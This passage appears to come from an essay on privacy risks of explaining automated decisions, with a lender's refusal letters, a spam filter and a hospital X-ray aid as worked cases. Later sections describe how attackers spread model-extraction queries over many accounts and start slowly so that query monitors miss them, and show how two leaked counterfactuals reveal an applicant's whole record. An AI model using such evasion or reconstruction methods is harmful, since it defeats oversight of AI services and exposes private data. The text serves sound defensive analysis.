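| Rival | The formula | Applies through brokers | Gradients, then exact counterfactuals |
| Letter thief | The applicant's income and payment record | Steals a letter or a password | SHAP values |
| Dishonest applicant | A loan | Reads his own refusal or a friend's | An exact figure for something nobody checks |
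| Contractor | Customers' records | Opens logs and debugging screens | Explanations of real cases |
| The lender itself | Fewer complaints | Writes the explanation | Freedom to choose the method and reference group |

The lender can easily leave the gradient out of the letter, since it gives a rival everything it needs and gives the applicant almost nothing she can use. The lender also leaves out SHAP values, because they let the thief recover her whole record and a short ranked list of reasons is nearly as useful to her. The surrogate is wrong about some applicants, and the lender couldn't withdraw it once it was public. The three-condition rule is true but doesn't show her what changes would be enough for approval.

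The lender should keep the €35,000 figure in the letter, provided it checks payslips. Disclosing it saves a rival only about 27 applications, and it is the most useful line in the letter. The lender should leave out the four years at her address until it starts asking for tenancy agreements.

The lender has to keep "recent missed payment" in the letter, even though a neighbour could read it. American law requires the reason, and in Europe the applicant would struggle to contest the decision without it. The lender therefore has to protect the letter itself, for example by putting it behind a login instead of sending it by post.

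### What each recipient gets

| Explanation | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | No | No | Yes, on the lender's computers | Yes |
| SHAP values | No | Only the order of the three features | Yes, with the reference group | For invented applicants |
| Counterfactual | Income figure only | The same figure | All the candidates, and the rule for choosing among them | For invented applicants |
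| Rule | No | No | Yes | For invented applicants |
| Global surrogate | No | No | Yes, with its error rate | Yes |
| Plain reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, as sent | For invented applicants |

The staff columns partly follow *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies that uses an online loan system with seven features as an example. In that example, a bank executive may open a customer's explanation only if the customer needs a person's help to understand it. Developers and quality engineers see explanations only for invented cases that reproduce a fault.

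An invented case has to differ from the real one. Many people share our applicant's three values, but in a model with 200 features, a "synthetic" record that exactly copied a real customer's would still describe that customer.

Hiding sensitive features from the loan officer may not be enough either. Allana and colleagues give the example of staff guessing a customer's age from the length of his credit history. Our lender has a milder version of this problem, because someone who has lived at one address for 30 years must be at least 30.

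Telling the officer too little also does harm. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a loan officer who comes to believe that income was the only reason for a rejection. Such an officer might advise our applicant to find a better-paid job and never mention her address. The table therefore gives the officer all three features in order, although the letter names only two as the main reasons.

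The auditor gets more information than anyone else, so she could also leak the most. Removing names from the files would not make them safe to hand over. Hall and colleagues recall how organisations published "anonymised" data, including people's Netflix histories, and researchers then showed how to identify the people in it. By then, nobody could undo the publication. If the auditor works on the lender's computers, she can choose her own cases without taking a copy of the files away.

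The lender could make the applicant's income figure less exact. Sokol and Flach suggest adding noise or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older", but warn that noise may reduce people's trust. "A slightly higher income" would leave our applicant guessing at the amount and might not satisfy European law.

Rounding up to the next €5,000 is better, because anyone who reaches the stated figure still gets the loan if nothing else changes. A rival would then know each limit only to within €5,000 and would need about six more applications to narrow it to €100. Copying the formula would take about 21 applications instead of three. But some honest applicants would wait until they earned almost €5,000 more than they needed to.

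### Two safe explanations that are unsafe together

Suppose the lender starts checking addresses and wants to be more helpful. It adds a second counterfactual to the letter, telling her that four years at her address would also have been enough. A thief who has bought the formula from a rival reads the letter.

The €35,000 figure gives him one equation:

7 − 3 × missed payments + 0.5 × years = 5

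One missed payment and two years at the address would fit, but so would two missed payments and eight years, or three and fourteen. Her income could be anything below €35,000.

The four-year figure gives him another:

2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 2 = 5

An income of €15,000 with no missed payments would fit, and so would €30,000 with one or €45,000 with two. He also knows she has lived there for less than four years.

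Either figure alone leaves several possibilities, but together they leave only one. The first equation's only solution with less than four years of residence is two years and one missed payment. Her income must then be €30,000, so the thief has her whole record.

This makes it harder to follow the advice to give applicants several different options. The lender could print one figure in the letter and let the applicant ask about others after she logs in, so that a stolen letter contains only one.

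Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a service with several outputs has to withstand the strongest attack that combines them. Testing each output separately would have missed this problem and the combination of token bias and probabilities that exposed part of OpenAI's models.

### Access and storage

Role-based access is the obvious way to enforce the recipient table. Many researchers recommend it, but hardly anyone has tested it for explanations. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments for most defences that alter the explanation, but list access control and retention limits as proposals. Allana and colleagues recommend need-to-know access in their review, but leave evaluating their recommendations to future work. In their later experiments, they tested synthetic data, private training and noise.

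The lack of tests matters less than it would for a new algorithm, because companies have long experience with permissions in other systems. But without tests, nobody knows how often staff share explanations they shouldn't, or how much worse officers do their jobs with a reduced view. The lender can still check that the permissions work by logging in as an applicant and trying to fetch the auditor's version.

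Stored explanations need the same care as the applications they describe. To guard against stolen or leaked reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend login checks, minimal permissions, encryption, limits on how long reports are kept, and a record of who opens them. If the lender refuses 1,000 people a day and keeps every letter for ten years, one theft could expose about 3.65 million letters. Keeping them for one year would cut that to 365,000.

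Deleting letters too soon would hurt applicants who appeal and auditors who want to compare cases. The lender could keep one protected copy of each letter for as long as a dispute is likely, and delete the extra copies in error logs and email folders.

### What a query budget can do

A limit on requests per person doesn't cap an attacker's total, because the attacker can use several identities. The number of identities needed is the number of requests the attack takes divided by the limit, rounded up. For example, an attack that takes 100 requests needs five identities if each can make 20.

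| Attack | Requests needed | Identities at 2 requests each | Identities at 20 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's formula, from a gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lender's formula, from counterfactuals | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lender's formula, from bare decisions | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| AUTOLYCUS on a breast cancer model | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| *MEGEX* on an image classifier | 2.5 million | 1.25 million | 125,000 |

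Request limits work best against attacks that need millions of requests. The more each explanation reveals, the fewer requests an attacker needs, and no limit helps if one gradient is enough for the attack.

A limit also raises the attacker's costs. Viganò and Magazzeni observe that nobody would use a million-dollar machine to steal a few thousand dollars. In the lender's case, identities are fairly expensive, since each has to be a real person with a credit record. But if a rival paid 15 testers €200 each, he would spend only €3,000, probably far less than the formula is worth to him.

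Online accounts are cheaper. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a new account replaced each one it banned.

Limiting applications also inconveniences honest people. With a limit of two a year, someone who is refused, corrects one mistake and then finds another would have to wait to apply again. The lender could exempt corrections that the credit agency confirms, since a rival can't easily produce those.

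### Spotting an attacker by his requests

Anomaly detection looks for requests that differ from ordinary use. Many systems examine each account separately, so attackers can evade them, as they can a query budget, by spreading requests over many accounts. *D-ADD* (2025), a defence of this kind, examines at most 64 of an account's requests at a time. The paper acknowledges the weakness but argues that attackers would need thousands of accounts, because copying an image classifier takes millions of requests. That argument is reasonable for large classifiers, but an attacker who needs only 100 requests could send 50 from each of two accounts.

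Another approach is to judge each request by its content, regardless of who sends it. *FlowGuard* (2026) does this for systems that detect intrusions into energy networks, by measuring how likely a request would be in normal traffic. Its tests include an attacker who spreads requests over 100 identities. The method is suited to detecting attackers who generate artificial inputs, but if a rival sent real people to the lender, their requests would look normal.

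A provider can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this on real conversations with a chatbot. The simulated attacker sent about 1,640 requests a week from 50 accounts, each no busier than a typical user. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost nothing. A monitor that compared accounts caught the simplest campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, when tested on 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design it.

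The attacker's accounts made up at least 14% of the monitored accounts, a far higher share than a large provider would face. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. An attacker could also weaken the monitor by starting slowly, so that it learned to treat the attacker's requests as normal.

The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the attacker's model by at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

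Khilar's monitor also can't distinguish theft from other coordinated work. When honest users working from three or ten accounts tested the chatbot on a standard set of mathematics problems, the monitor raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks. A lender would have the same trouble with a broker who specialises in young tenants, whose applications resemble one another.

Evidence from outside the requests can help find an attacker's accounts. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of the attacker's accounts, the monitor found nearly all the rest, although this test assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign. A shared phone number or bank account could help the lender identify an initial set of accounts.

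Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports much better results. The company says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. This is encouraging, but the company can count only the harvesting it recognises, so the figure could leave out campaigns that look like ordinary use.

### Testing the policy

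The lender can test how much its letters would help the rival by asking two colleagues who don't know the formula to copy it. Both send in test applications, but one sees only the decisions and the other also gets the letters. After each application, the lender measures the fidelity of both copies. Oksuz and colleagues recommend this running comparison because final scores may not show whether an explanation saved ten requests or a million. They also recommend checking copies on random inputs as well as typical ones, since a copy can do well on ordinary applicants and still get rare cases wrong.

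If the letters give exact figures, one colleague should finish after about three applications and the other after about 30. The lender should decide before the test how large a gap it will accept, or it will be tempted to approve whatever it finds.

Another tester should use everything an attacker could reach, including letters, the web form, a broker's account and the telephone line. He might learn the income figure from a letter and then persuade an officer to reveal the number of years. A separate test should cover the thief, using letters about invented people. The lender should look at the worst results as well as the average, because letters that are vague about most applicants could still identify someone with an unusual record.

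The testers need to know exactly how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers quickly broke most published defences against adversarial examples, often because the original tests used only existing attacks. They consider it only the minimum for a defence to stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. If the lender rounds its income figures, for instance, the tester should know the rounding rule and combine the rounded figures with bare decisions. Copying the formula then takes about 21 applications. A tester who treated the rounded figures as exact would produce a poor copy and make the defence look stronger than it is.

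An empty letter would do best on all these tests, so the lender also has to measure whether its letters are useful. It could invent an applicant whose record contains a mistake, give 100 people a letter with plain reasons and another 100 the full letter, and ask both groups which detail is wrong and what would get the applicant the loan. If the people who see the income figure don't give better answers, the lender has little reason to risk including it.

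Following a written policy is no substitute for this test. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes developers on a university course who had to follow a policy when writing explanations of a model that screens for an eye disease. They had lessons on methods such as LIME but none on the disease or on communicating with patients, and they struggled to produce meaningful explanations.

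### When to review it

The lender should repeat the exercise when something changes that the decision depended on:

- It retrains the model or adds features, since a larger model could start to reveal who was in its training data.
- It gives explanations to someone new, such as a comparison site.
- Researchers publish a better attack on a type of explanation it uses.
- A relevant law changes.
- Someone steals letters, or staff find more forged payslips than usual.

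A fixed date each year would catch slower changes, such as a gradual rise in applications from one broker.

### A spam filter

The same procedure gives a different answer for a spam filter. Its explanations may go to senders, receivers and the provider's analysts. A sender whose message doesn't arrive may be an honest business or a spammer who will try again within seconds. The spammer can very easily change the wording, and no document like a payslip can show whether the new version is honest.

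The filter should therefore give senders very little information. An honest business mainly needs to know that the filter blocked its message and how to ask for a review. Not knowing the reasons causes it some inconvenience, but a list of suspicious words would immediately help a spammer.

The owner of the mailbox can be shown much more, because he has no wish to get spam past the filter. Sokol and Flach describe an email classifier by Kulesza and colleagues that shows its user which words counted for and against each category, and lets him change their weights. This helps him correct the filter.

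A spammer can also open a mailbox, send himself messages and read the explanations. If every mailbox uses the same filter, he learns the words that the provider withholds from senders. The provider could instead explain only what the filter has learned from that mailbox owner's corrections, which would reveal little about anyone else's mailbox.

### A hospital decision aid

A doctor who uses a model to read X-rays already has the image, so a heat map gives her no new private information. Patients also have little opportunity to fake a scan. Withholding the map would prevent almost no harm and could lead her to trust a wrong result, so she should get a detailed explanation.

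But doctors don't all need the same detail. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) contrasts a senior cardiologist with an overworked junior doctor, who may have much less time to study an explanation during an urgent alert. The hospital could show a short reason first and let the doctor open the rest.

The main risk begins when explanations leave the treatment room, for example in a conference talk or a supplier's error log. Someone could partly reconstruct a scan from its heat map, so the hospital should protect the map as it protects the scan. It should also avoid explaining a result by showing similar scans from the training data, because those belong to other patients.

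In *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), physicians receive the X-ray, the prediction and the explanation first, and patients get their results only after a physician has certified the prediction and explanation. This protects patients from being alarmed by a mistake, but it delays their results and depends on the physician noticing the error. It could also become a reason to give patients no explanation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that designing for clinicians can exclude the person most affected by the decision. The scan is the patient's own, so privacy is no reason to withhold its explanation, and the physician could pass on a plain version with the result.
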